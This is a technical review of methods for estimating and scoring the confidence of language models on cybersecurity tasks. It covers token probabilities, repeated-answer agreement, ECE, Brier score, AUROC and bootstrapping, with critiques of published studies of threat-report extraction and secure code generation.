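The figure of 0.55 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the whole list is right, but it is too low for any single CVE in it. If the CVEs are scored separately, each needs its own product. A single threshold for all fields would also reject CVEs more readily than group names.

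The effect depends on how many tokens are uncertain. Mezzi and colleagues limited the method of entry to a fixed list that included "spear-phishing via service" and "spear-phishing attachment". Once the model has written the first word after "spear-phishing", any remaining tokens are nearly certain and hardly lower the product.

A common remedy is to adjust for length by taking the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n probabilities. This gives 0.98 for every field in the table. But it can hide a single uncertain token. If nine of the ten tokens in a CVE ID have a probability of 1 and the other has a probability of 0.5, the product correctly gives 0.5, while the geometric mean gives 0.93.

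Liu and colleagues also list the option of showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the confidence figure. The figure then comes from a single word, however long the answer is.

None of these adjustments helps when the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. If it gives "APT41" a probability of 0.5 and "Winnti Group" 0.4, and the answer key treats them as the same group, its confidence in that group should be 0.9. When a model reasons in writing before answering, the confidence figure can instead be too high. Once it has written that the attackers must have used a certain CVE, it will repeat that CVE with a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

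### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because their other two models did not give them token probabilities. Google officially introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*).

Access has since become less dependable. The table summarises what users have reported on the OpenAI and Google developer forums.

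| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reasoning models from o1-preview to the first GPT-5 | Not available |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Available with reasoning off, but missing when the provider enforces a JSON format |
| GPT-5.4 | Available with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.4 mini | A request for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | Not available |

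The OpenAI entries come from three threads, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, *GPT-5.1/5.2* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. The Gemini entries come from J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that logprobs worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then stopped working overnight. One added that they had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5.

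These are individual users' experiences, not official lists, and they cover only two providers. Before planning a study around token probabilities, an evaluator should send a test request to the exact model and settings the study will use. The JSON problem affects the method of Mezzi and colleagues. Describing the JSON format in the prompt, instead of having the provider enforce it, may avoid the problem.

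Running a model on one's own hardware avoids dependence on a provider, but downloadable weights alone don't guarantee access to token probabilities. Siddiq and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose weights are public, through a hosting service that didn't return these probabilities, so they couldn't use the token-probability method with this model.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that match the main answer as the confidence. If 14 of 20 replies name the same CVE, the confidence is 70%. This requires no special access, but the temperature has to be above 0, since otherwise nearly all replies will match. Agreement depends on the temperature, as in the earlier example with two candidate CVEs, so figures from different temperatures are not comparable.

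The number of replies limits the precision of the estimate. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five replies and 11 with 20. Repeating long inputs also uses many tokens. Reading an average report from Mezzi and colleagues' collection 20 times would take about 80,000 input tokens, and doing this for all 350 reports would take 28 million.

CVE numbers are easy to match across replies, and so are group names if there is a list of aliases. Free-text replies usually need a second model to sort them by meaning. Two programs can look different and contain the same flaw, so comparing the text of generated code is a poor way to judge its security.

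Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets 100% confidence. It can also be too low when several answers are right, because a model that alternates between two correct CVEs gets only 50% for each.

For numerical answers, the evaluator can measure the spread of the replies instead of the share that match. Bhusal and colleagues had models calculate CVSS scores five times and measured the standard deviation, which was generally larger for smaller models. The evaluator could turn such a spread into a confidence figure by calculating the share of replies within, say, half a point of the main answer.

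### Reasoning about possible errors first

A longer version of stated confidence has the model look for reasons its answer might be wrong before it gives a number. Siddiq and colleagues had the models list possible vulnerabilities in the code first. The idea is that after noticing a missing input check, a model should state a lower probability that the code is secure.

This needs no special access and only one extra reply, but the reply is longer. When Bhusal and colleagues asked for detailed explanations along with the answers, response times rose by as much as 35 times on the CVSS calculations. That test concerned answers rather than confidence, but in both cases the extra time comes from the longer reply.

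This method can fail if the model reasons its way to high confidence in a wrong answer, or if it lists so many generic risks that its confidence drops for right and wrong answers alike. The evaluator should therefore check whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, not only whether it has fallen overall.

### Four methods on 100 secure-coding tasks

Siddiq and colleagues compared four methods on SALLM, a set of 100 Python programming tasks that each invite a particular kind of security flaw. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next in February 2026. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 36,000 programs. Only 12% to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, compared with 16% to 17% of Gemini's and 5% to 7% of Qwen's.

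The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Lower is better. The ranges cover all six temperatures, except in the last row.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.46–0.48 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | No access |
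| "Sampling-based consistency" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Self-consistency", temperature 0 / 0.6 | 0.55 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.18 |

At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence averaged about 60%, although only 14.5% of its programs were secure. The exact calibration errors are uncertain because the paper contains a second, different set of results for stated confidence on the same tasks and doesn't explain the difference. In that second set, the ECE is 0.40 to 0.43 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.16 to 0.17 for Gemini and about 0.25 for Qwen. Stated confidence is much better calibrated than token probability in both sets.

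**Token probability** gave GPT-4o-mini's programs an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers say only that they aggregated the probabilities. They must have used some kind of average, because the product for a 200-token program would be below 0.02 even if every token had a probability of 0.98. An average mainly measures how predictable the code is, and insecure code is often very predictable because the training data contains so much of it. At temperature 0, 85.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure, and nearly all of these (85.0% of the total) had a confidence of at least 0.8.

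**"Sampling-based consistency"** has a near-zero expected calibration error (ECE) because of how the researchers calculated it. They ran the security tests on all 20 programs for a task and used the share that passed as the confidence for each program. If three of the 20 passed, every program got a confidence of 15%, and exactly 15% of them were secure. Confidence therefore equals accuracy for every task, so the ECE would be zero for any model.

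This method compares the model's answers with the answer key, whereas real agreement compares them with each other. A user relying on a confidence figure doesn't have the answer key, and one who had the tests could run them on the program directly. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish between programs for the same task, but not that it needs the test results. Its low ECE is not evidence in favour of sampling repeated answers.

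**"Self-consistency"** is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the methods section, it is the reasoning prompt, in which the model lists possible vulnerabilities and then gives one number. According to the results section, it requires multiple generations per query, which would fit a method that samples several replies and combines them.

The results don't show which procedure the researchers used. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell from about 70% at temperature 0 to about 15% at temperature 1, while its stated confidence without the reasoning step stayed at about 60%. Agreement among samples would fall like this, because replies vary more at higher temperatures. But agreement should be close to 100% at temperature 0, where Qwen's average confidence was only about 50%. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the scripts that accompany the paper.

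If these were single reasoning replies, reasoning first made calibration worse at temperature 0 for all three models, and much worse for Gemini (0.70 compared with about 0.25). The researchers emphasise the higher temperatures, where they report an ECE of about 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. The Qwen figure can't be right, because Qwen's average confidence was still 11 points above its accuracy at temperature 1, and the ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

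GPT-4o-mini could also have achieved its low error without identifying which programs were secure. At temperature 1, 12.2% of its programs were secure. Stating 12.2% confidence for every program would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) of 0.107, slightly better than the actual score of 0.12. The confidence figures may therefore have improved mainly by falling towards the average.

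Siddiq and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is the most practical of the four methods. That seems fair, since it was the only method that had a clear procedure, worked without token probabilities and gave a separate figure for each program. But the figures were far too high, and the study doesn't separately measure how well they distinguish secure programs from insecure ones.

### Twenty-nine scores for vulnerability detection

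Token probabilities are easier to use when the model is judging existing code, because the answer can be a single word. *UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan et al., 2025) presents a toolkit with 29 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty. Some use the output probabilities, while others compare repeated runs, reword the input, or examine the model's reasoning or intermediate layers. Many produce a score with no fixed scale, which an evaluator would have to convert into a probability before measuring calibration.

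The researchers tested the toolkit on Devign, a collection of C functions labelled vulnerable or not. They used CodeBERT, a code model they trained further on Devign, and ChatGLM3-6B, a general chat model without that training. Both are old and small by current standards. For each method, they calculated the correlation between the uncertainty score and whether the model's answer was right.

| Method | CodeBERT | ChatGLM3 |
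|---|---|---|
| Average probability | −0.953 | 0.295 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.829 | 0.293 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | −0.106 | −0.111 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.127 | 0.185 |
| Variation when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 0.049 | 0.045 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that token probabilities work well for CodeBERT. However, they describe average probability, negative log-likelihood and perplexity as measures of how well the predictions fit the correct labels. If the scores use the probability of the correct label, a strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because with two possible answers that probability is above 0.5 exactly when the model is right. These measures have three of the four strongest correlations for CodeBERT. The fourth mirrors average probability exactly (0.953), so it probably contains the same information.

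The measures that a user could calculate without the correct label did much worse. The probability of the chosen answer had a correlation of about 0.11 with correctness, so it explained about 1% of the variation. Methods that needed ten runs were no better. Methods based on reasoning or rewording, which the researchers could test only on ChatGLM3, were no better either. The highest correlation among these was 0.256, and it wasn't statistically significant.

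Some of the 29 methods are also the same measure under different names, at least on yes-or-no questions. If a model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.7, its answer has a probability of 0.7, a "least confidence" of 0.3 and a margin of 0.4 over the other answer. Each can be calculated from any of the others, and their correlations are identical apart from the sign.

The signs of the results are another reason for caution. The researchers say they coded right answers as 1, but most of the CodeBERT results make sense only if 1 means wrong. For ChatGLM3, average probability and negative log-likelihood have the same sign, although one should fall as the other rises. The study is more useful as a list of methods to try than as a ranking of them.

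### Choosing a method

Studies on general questions give some guidance on whether to use stated confidence or repeated answers. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, asked models to judge their own answers and measured how much 21 answers to each question varied in meaning. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

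| Question set | Format | Stated confidence | Best of three measures on 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple choice | 0.895 | 0.653 |
| CommonSense QA | Multiple choice | 0.743 | 0.645 |
| Natural Questions | Open | 0.715 | 0.709 |
| SimpleQA | Open | 0.632 | 0.769 |

Stated confidence did better than repeated answers on multiple-choice questions and used a fraction of the compute. Repeated answers did better on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, however, repeated answers also did better on the multiple-choice CommonSense QA.

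Stated confidence works particularly poorly on questions with several right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 methods of estimating confidence on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how much discarding the least confident answers improved average answer quality, with 0 for random and 1 for perfect. On questions with a single right answer, stated confidence scored 0.61, among the best. When they rewrote the questions to accept any of several answers, it fell to 0.26, the largest drop of any method. Semantic entropy, which combines token probabilities with disagreement among repeated answers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Stated confidence could do similarly poorly when an analyst asks a model for one technique from a report that describes ten.

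The table below applies these findings to security tasks. For tasks other than judging and writing code, its choices are based on results for general questions and on how the methods work, so each choice needs testing on questions with known answers.

| Task | With text output only | With token probabilities | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice or true/false questions | Ask for a number with the answer | Compare the probabilities of the options | The number must belong to the answer being graded |
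| One CVE, group or date from a report | Agreement among 10 to 20 replies | Product over the tokens of that item | Aliases, and mistakes that recur in every reply |
| A list of CVEs or techniques | Share of replies that include each item | A separate product for each item | A product over the whole list is too low for single items |
| CVE-to-CWE mapping | Agreement among replies | Product over the tokens of the CWE number | Several categories may be right |
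| CVSS scoring | Share of replies within a fixed distance of the main score | Probability of the value chosen for each metric | Set the distance before seeing the results |
| Judging code | Ask for a number, or use agreement | Probability of "vulnerable" compared with "safe" | Weak link with correctness in published results |
| Writing secure code | Ask for a number in a separate request | Probability of "true" when asked whether the finished code is secure | Run the available tests first, and don't average over the program's tokens |

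## Scoring confidence against correctness

The usual measures of calibration and discrimination use only two numbers per answer: the confidence p, from 0 to 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about which CVE attackers exploited and states one of three confidence levels each time.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
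|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The model is right 64 times, so its accuracy is 0.64. Its average confidence is 0.76.

### Reliability diagram, ECE and overconfidence gap

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group of answers against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.7 lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident at those levels, and the point for 0.5 lies slightly above it. The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, because a point based on five answers can be far from the diagonal by chance.

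The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each group b by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.14. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

The sign of the overconfidence gap shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall. The gap is the average confidence minus the accuracy, or 0.76 − 0.64 = +0.12. It is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident group offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two. This offsetting can hide serious calibration errors. If a model states confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 equally often and is right 70% of the time at each, its gap is zero but its ECE is 0.20.

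Some studies, including *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), square the distances, average them and take the square root. This root-mean-square version gives 0.15 in the example. It is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups, so one study's root-mean-square figure isn't directly comparable with another's ECE.

### Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

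Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A right answer given at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 50 answers at 0.9 therefore add 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5. Those at 0.7 add 7.5 and those at 0.5 add 5, for a total of 25. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25.

A model's expected Brier score is best when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7 and the stated confidence is c, the expected score is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which equals (c − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest at c = 0.7. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

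As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example:

0.0235 (calibration) − 0.0039 (resolution) + 0.2304 (uncertainty) = 0.25

The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared distances from the diagonal. Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the three groups (0.70, 0.60 and 0.55) lie from the overall 0.64. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.64 × 0.36. It makes up most of the score, although it does not depend on the confidence figures.

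A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. A model that is right 96% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.04, while one that is right 64% of the time and always states 64% scores 0.23. Only the second model is calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists treating a low score as evidence of good calibration among common misreadings. Mezzi and colleagues make a related mistake when they describe a Brier score of zero as perfect calibration. A score of zero requires more than calibration, because the model must state 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one.

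The Brier skill score, described in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), makes the Brier score easier to interpret by dividing it by the score of a naive forecast and subtracting the result from 1. If the naive forecast always states the overall accuracy, 64%, the skill score in the example is 1 − 0.25/0.2304 = −0.09. The negative score means the model's confidence figures were worse than that forecast.

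### AUROC

AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, measures discrimination. Ties count half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

Pairing each of the example's 64 right answers with each of its 36 wrong answers gives 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 897 pairs, and the two are equal in 840. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (897 + 420)/2,304 = 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Ties matter a lot when a model uses few confidence levels. Giving them no credit here would produce 0.39, which looks worse than chance.

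If the model lowered every confidence figure by 0.2, its AUROC would still be 0.57, because the order of the answers would be the same. For this reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats AUROC as less useful for deployment. But a team that has time to check only some answers needs them ranked well more than it needs accurate percentages. If it checks the 20 answers with a confidence of 0.5, it finds 9 of the 36 errors, compared with about 7 in a random 20. This model's confidence is therefore little help in choosing which answers to check, as the low AUROC suggests.

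### False Trust rate

The False Trust rate is the share of all answers that are wrong although their confidence is at or above a threshold t:

False Trust(t) = (wrong answers with p ≥ t) / N

At a threshold of 0.8, 15 of the 100 answers in the example are wrong but confident, so the rate is 15%. But a user who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 accepts only 50 answers, and 15 of those, or 30%, are wrong. The 30% figure is the one to use in deciding how far to trust a confident answer, because it divides the 15 errors by the number of confident answers instead of by all 100.

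Siddiq and colleagues define the False Trust rate as a share of all answers, but later write that GPT-4o-mini's programs are insecure about 33% of the time when its confidence is at least 0.8. That figure is close to their False Trust rate of 33.9%, so it appears to be the share of all programs that were both high-confidence and insecure. The share of high-confidence programs that were insecure is much higher. About 14% of all programs were secure, so even if all of those were high-confidence, at least 70% of the high-confidence programs were insecure (33.9/47.9).

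The False Trust rate also depends heavily on the threshold. A model whose stated confidence never exceeds 0.79 has a rate of zero at a threshold of 0.8, however many errors it makes.

### A constant answer with perfect calibration

As earlier examples showed, a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The table compares the original confidence levels for the 100 answers with this strategy, and with a version that replaces each level with the accuracy of its group (0.70, 0.60 and 0.55).

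| Measure | Original | Always 0.64 | Group accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence gap | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| False Trust rate at 0.8 | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Always stating 0.64 improves every measure except AUROC, which falls to 0.50 because the confidence figures no longer rank the answers. The group accuracies give only a slightly better Brier score because the original confidence levels separated right from wrong answers poorly.

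Real models can come close to this. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that the ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidence figures fall within a narrow range near its average accuracy, so they show calibration plots next to the ECE. The problem is worst on easy tests. A model that scores 96% on a question set and states 99% confidence every time has an ECE of only 0.03.

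Matta and colleagues add that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. If a model always states 70% confidence and is right on 90% of questions about weakness types and 50% of questions about attribution, its ECE is zero on an equal mix of the two but 0.20 on either type alone. The result for the mix would mislead a company that uses the model only for attribution, so it helps to report each task separately.

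### How many bins to use

The three confidence levels in the example form natural groups, but token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. The evaluator therefore has to sort them into bins, and the ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Siddiq and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, and Matta and colleagues used 20.

Bins that are too wide hide errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. With a single bin, the ECE in the example falls from 0.14 to 0.12, which equals the overconfidence gap. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the ECE is 0.14 if answers with a confidence of exactly 0.5 go into the lower bin and 0.12 if they go into the upper one. The rule for assigning answers on a boundary therefore belongs in the method description, particularly since models often state round numbers.

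Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few answers, so its accuracy varies by chance. The ECE counts every distance as positive, so these variations add up instead of cancelling out. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of about 80%, and the evaluator sorts 100 answers into ten bins of ten, the expected ECE is about 0.10.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias using simulated data modelled on image classifiers, for which they knew the true calibration error. They found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so equal-width binning puts most answers in one bin and leaves the others nearly empty.

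Equal-sized bins suit token probabilities better than stated confidence. In the example, ten bins of ten answers would split the 50 answers at 0.9 randomly into five bins, and the ECE would depend on which answers shared a bin. Grouping answers by stated value and merging levels with few answers is simpler.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their procedure starts with two bins and adds more until a bin has lower accuracy than the one below it, a reversal they assume is noise. But if a language model's confidence really is unrelated to its accuracy in part of the range, the procedure would stop early and could hide the problem.

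Larger tests justify more bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number that grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so eight times as many answers justify twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict correctness from the confidence figures, but the result depends on how well the classifier fits.

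### How many answers to collect

Even a perfectly calibrated model with the example's three confidence levels would have an expected ECE of about 0.05 on 100 answers and about 0.02 on 1,000. An ECE of 0.04 on 100 answers is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

An evaluator can check whether an observed ECE could be due to chance by simulating a calibrated model. A program keeps the confidence figures and draws a new outcome for each answer, marking it right with a probability equal to its confidence. It repeats this a few thousand times and counts how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. In the example, an ECE of 0.14 or more would occur well under 1% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from the answers at 0.9, where a calibrated model would get about 45 right instead of 35. The gaps between confidence and accuracy at the other two levels could easily be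 due to chance.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, tests with fewer than 500 answers reliably detected only calibration errors above ten percentage points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 answers. The simulations used root-mean-square calibration error and evenly spread confidence scores, so the exact numbers will differ for other data. Still, most of the security test sets described earlier are too small to show that one model's calibration is two points better than another's.

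AUROC is also imprecise on small tests. The 95% interval for the example's AUROC of 0.57 runs from about 0.46 to 0.68, so the data don't show that the confidence figures rank answers better than chance. A small number of errors often limits the precision, as with GPT-5.4, which made 20 errors on CyberMetric.

### When vulnerable code is rare

Suppose two models classify 1,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. Both label every function safe, so both are wrong on the 20 vulnerable functions and 98% accurate overall. Model A gives 98% confidence for every function. Model B gives 70% confidence for 50 functions, 15 of them vulnerable, and 99.5% for the other 950, 5 of them vulnerable.

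| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | Below 0.001 |
| Brier score, all functions | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Brier score, vulnerable functions | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Brier score, safe functions | 0.0004 | 0.0032 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Model B is far more useful because a team that reviews model B's 50 least confident answers finds 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities, whereas 50 of model A's answers would contain about one. But the two models have practically the same ECE, and their overall Brier scores differ by only 0.005. *TCE* (2023) points out more generally that a small calibration error may reflect the rarity of the class instead of good calibration.

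Calculating the Brier score separately for vulnerable and safe functions shows the difference. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits this stratified version to Wallace and Dahabreh, who introduced it because the overall score can hide probabilities that are too low for the rarer class. A model could improve its score on vulnerable functions by calling everything vulnerable, so reports need to include both scores.

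AUROC doesn't depend on how rare vulnerabilities are. This makes it easier to compare across datasets, but it can also make a model look more useful than it is in practice. Model B has an AUROC of 0.86, yet 35 of the 50 functions it flags are harmless. A precision-recall curve shows this problem. The area under that curve has no fixed baseline, because a model that guesses scores roughly the share of functions that are vulnerable. That share, here 2%, should accompany the result.

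The Brier score also gives a missed vulnerability the same penalty as a false alarm made with the same confidence. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, warn that the score can rank medical tests inappropriately depending on how common the condition is. The same could happen with two code checkers if one misses more flaws and the other raises more false alarms.

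### Bootstrapping by question

Several answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, because a model that misunderstands the question will probably get most of its 20 attempts wrong. This correlation inflates the variance of an average by a factor called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones.

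Siddiq and colleagues collected 20 programs for each of 100 tasks and report a 95% interval of 31.8% to 35.9% for GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rate. That is almost exactly the interval for 2,000 independent programs, so they seem to have resampled programs instead of tasks. But their results suggest that programs for the same task are very similar. At temperature 1, about 12% of the programs were secure, which gives a total variance of 0.107, of which only about 0.03 was within tasks. This implies that the correlation ρ between programs for the same task is about 0.7 for whether a program is secure.

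If the False Trust results are equally correlated, the design effect is 1 + 0.7 × 19 = 14.3. The 2,000 programs would then provide as much information as 140 independent ones, and the margin would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 8, giving an interval of 26% to 42%.

A bootstrap by question takes the correlation into account without having to estimate it:

1. Draw 100 of the 100 questions at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
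2. Include all 20 answers to each drawn question, and include them twice if the question came up twice.
3. Recalculate every measure from the selected answers.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each measure as its 95% interval.

To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same drawn questions for both and records the difference each time.

When several questions come from one threat report, the evaluator should bootstrap by resampling whole reports. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error on a reading test from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

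Bootstrapping doesn't correct the ECE's upward bias. Resampling adds chance variation, so the resampled values tend to be higher than the original, and the interval will almost never include zero even for a calibrated model. The simulation described above is a better test for miscalibration. The intervals are also unreliable when there are few questions. GYROval cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors.

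### Partly correct answers and lists

Suppose attackers exploited CVEs A, B and C, and the model lists A, B and D. A single confidence figure for the whole list is hard to score because the list is only partly right. If the model gives each item its own confidence, say 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for D, the evaluator can score the three separately. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3 ≈ 0.14.

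*LitCab* (2023) applies this idea to paragraphs by splitting them into individual claims and assigning each one a confidence and a correctness judgment. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) also weights each fact by its relevance to the question. In a threat report summary, a correct but irrelevant sentence about the vendor would get little weight.

Scoring items separately leaves out the ones the model never mentions. CVE C has no confidence figure, so missing it doesn't affect the calibration result. A model that lists only the most obvious CVE could look very well calibrated, so recall has to be reported with the calibration figures. Evaluators can instead ask for a confidence for every CVE that appears in the report, including those the model would leave out. This covers the missed items but adds many easy negatives, which lower the ECE and Brier score just as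 safe functions do.

Long lists can also dominate the results, because a report with 20 CVEs counts 20 times as much as a report with one unless the evaluator averages within each report first. In either case, the bootstrap should resample whole reports rather than individual items.

Some single answers are partly correct, such as naming a group related to the real attackers, which CTIBench scores as "plausible". The simplest approach is to calculate the ECE twice, counting these answers first as wrong and then as right. If the ECE changes from 0.05 to 0.20, the conclusion about calibration depends more on the scoring rule than on the model.

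*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses graded scores, for example from 0 to 5, and compares them with the probabilities the model gives for each grade. An evaluator who uses partial credit has to ask the model for its confidence in the same terms as the score. A 70% chance that a list is completely right is different from an expectation that 70% of its items are right, and scoring one against the other would produce a calibration error even if the model's estimates were perfect.

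### What to report

Calibration is often missing from published results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none gave calibration figures. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that security benchmarks report the ECE, Brier score, False Trust rate and reliability diagrams. That list lacks a separate measure of discrimination, so a study should report at least the following:

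- **Data:** the model and date, the number of questions and of answers per question, how the model gave its confidence, and how many answers had no usable figure.
- **Accuracy and average confidence:** their difference is the overconfidence gap (0.64, 0.76 and +0.12 in the example).
- **A reliability diagram or table:** the number of answers, average confidence and accuracy in each bin.
- **ECE:** with the number and type of bins (0.14, with one group per stated level).
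- **Brier score:** next to the score for always stating the overall accuracy (0.25 compared with 0.23).
- **AUROC:** with ties counted as half (0.57).
- **False Trust rate:** with the threshold, the number of answers that reach it and the share of those that are wrong (15% at 0.8, with 50 answers, of which 30% are wrong).
- **Separate results for vulnerable and safe code:** or for any other classes of very different size, with the share of each.
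- **95% intervals:** from a bootstrap by question, or by report where several questions share one.

Publishing the question number, confidence and outcome for every answer takes little space and lets others recalculate all these figures with different bins or thresholds.

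## How well calibrated models are on security tasks

Most published measurements show that models are much more confident than accurate on security tasks, with calibration errors from about 0.15 to more than 0.9. The error depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers, and some of the published figures can't be right.

### GPT-4o on threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues used token probabilities to measure GPT-4o's calibration when it extracted facts from full reports and when it generated them from a group's name and description. Each table cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

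| Task and item | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: campaign (group and start date) | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Extraction: group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Extraction: CVEs | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Extraction: method of entry | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| Generation: goals | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
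| Generation: type of group | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| Generation: country | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Generation: CVEs | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Generation: method of entry | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 1.00 |

In many of the cells, the two scores are nearly equal. This happens when a model is close to 100% confident in every answer, because both scores are then close to the share of wrong answers. For campaigns without examples, 28% of the answers were wrong, and the scores were 0.25 and 0.26. GPT-4o's token probabilities therefore probably did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

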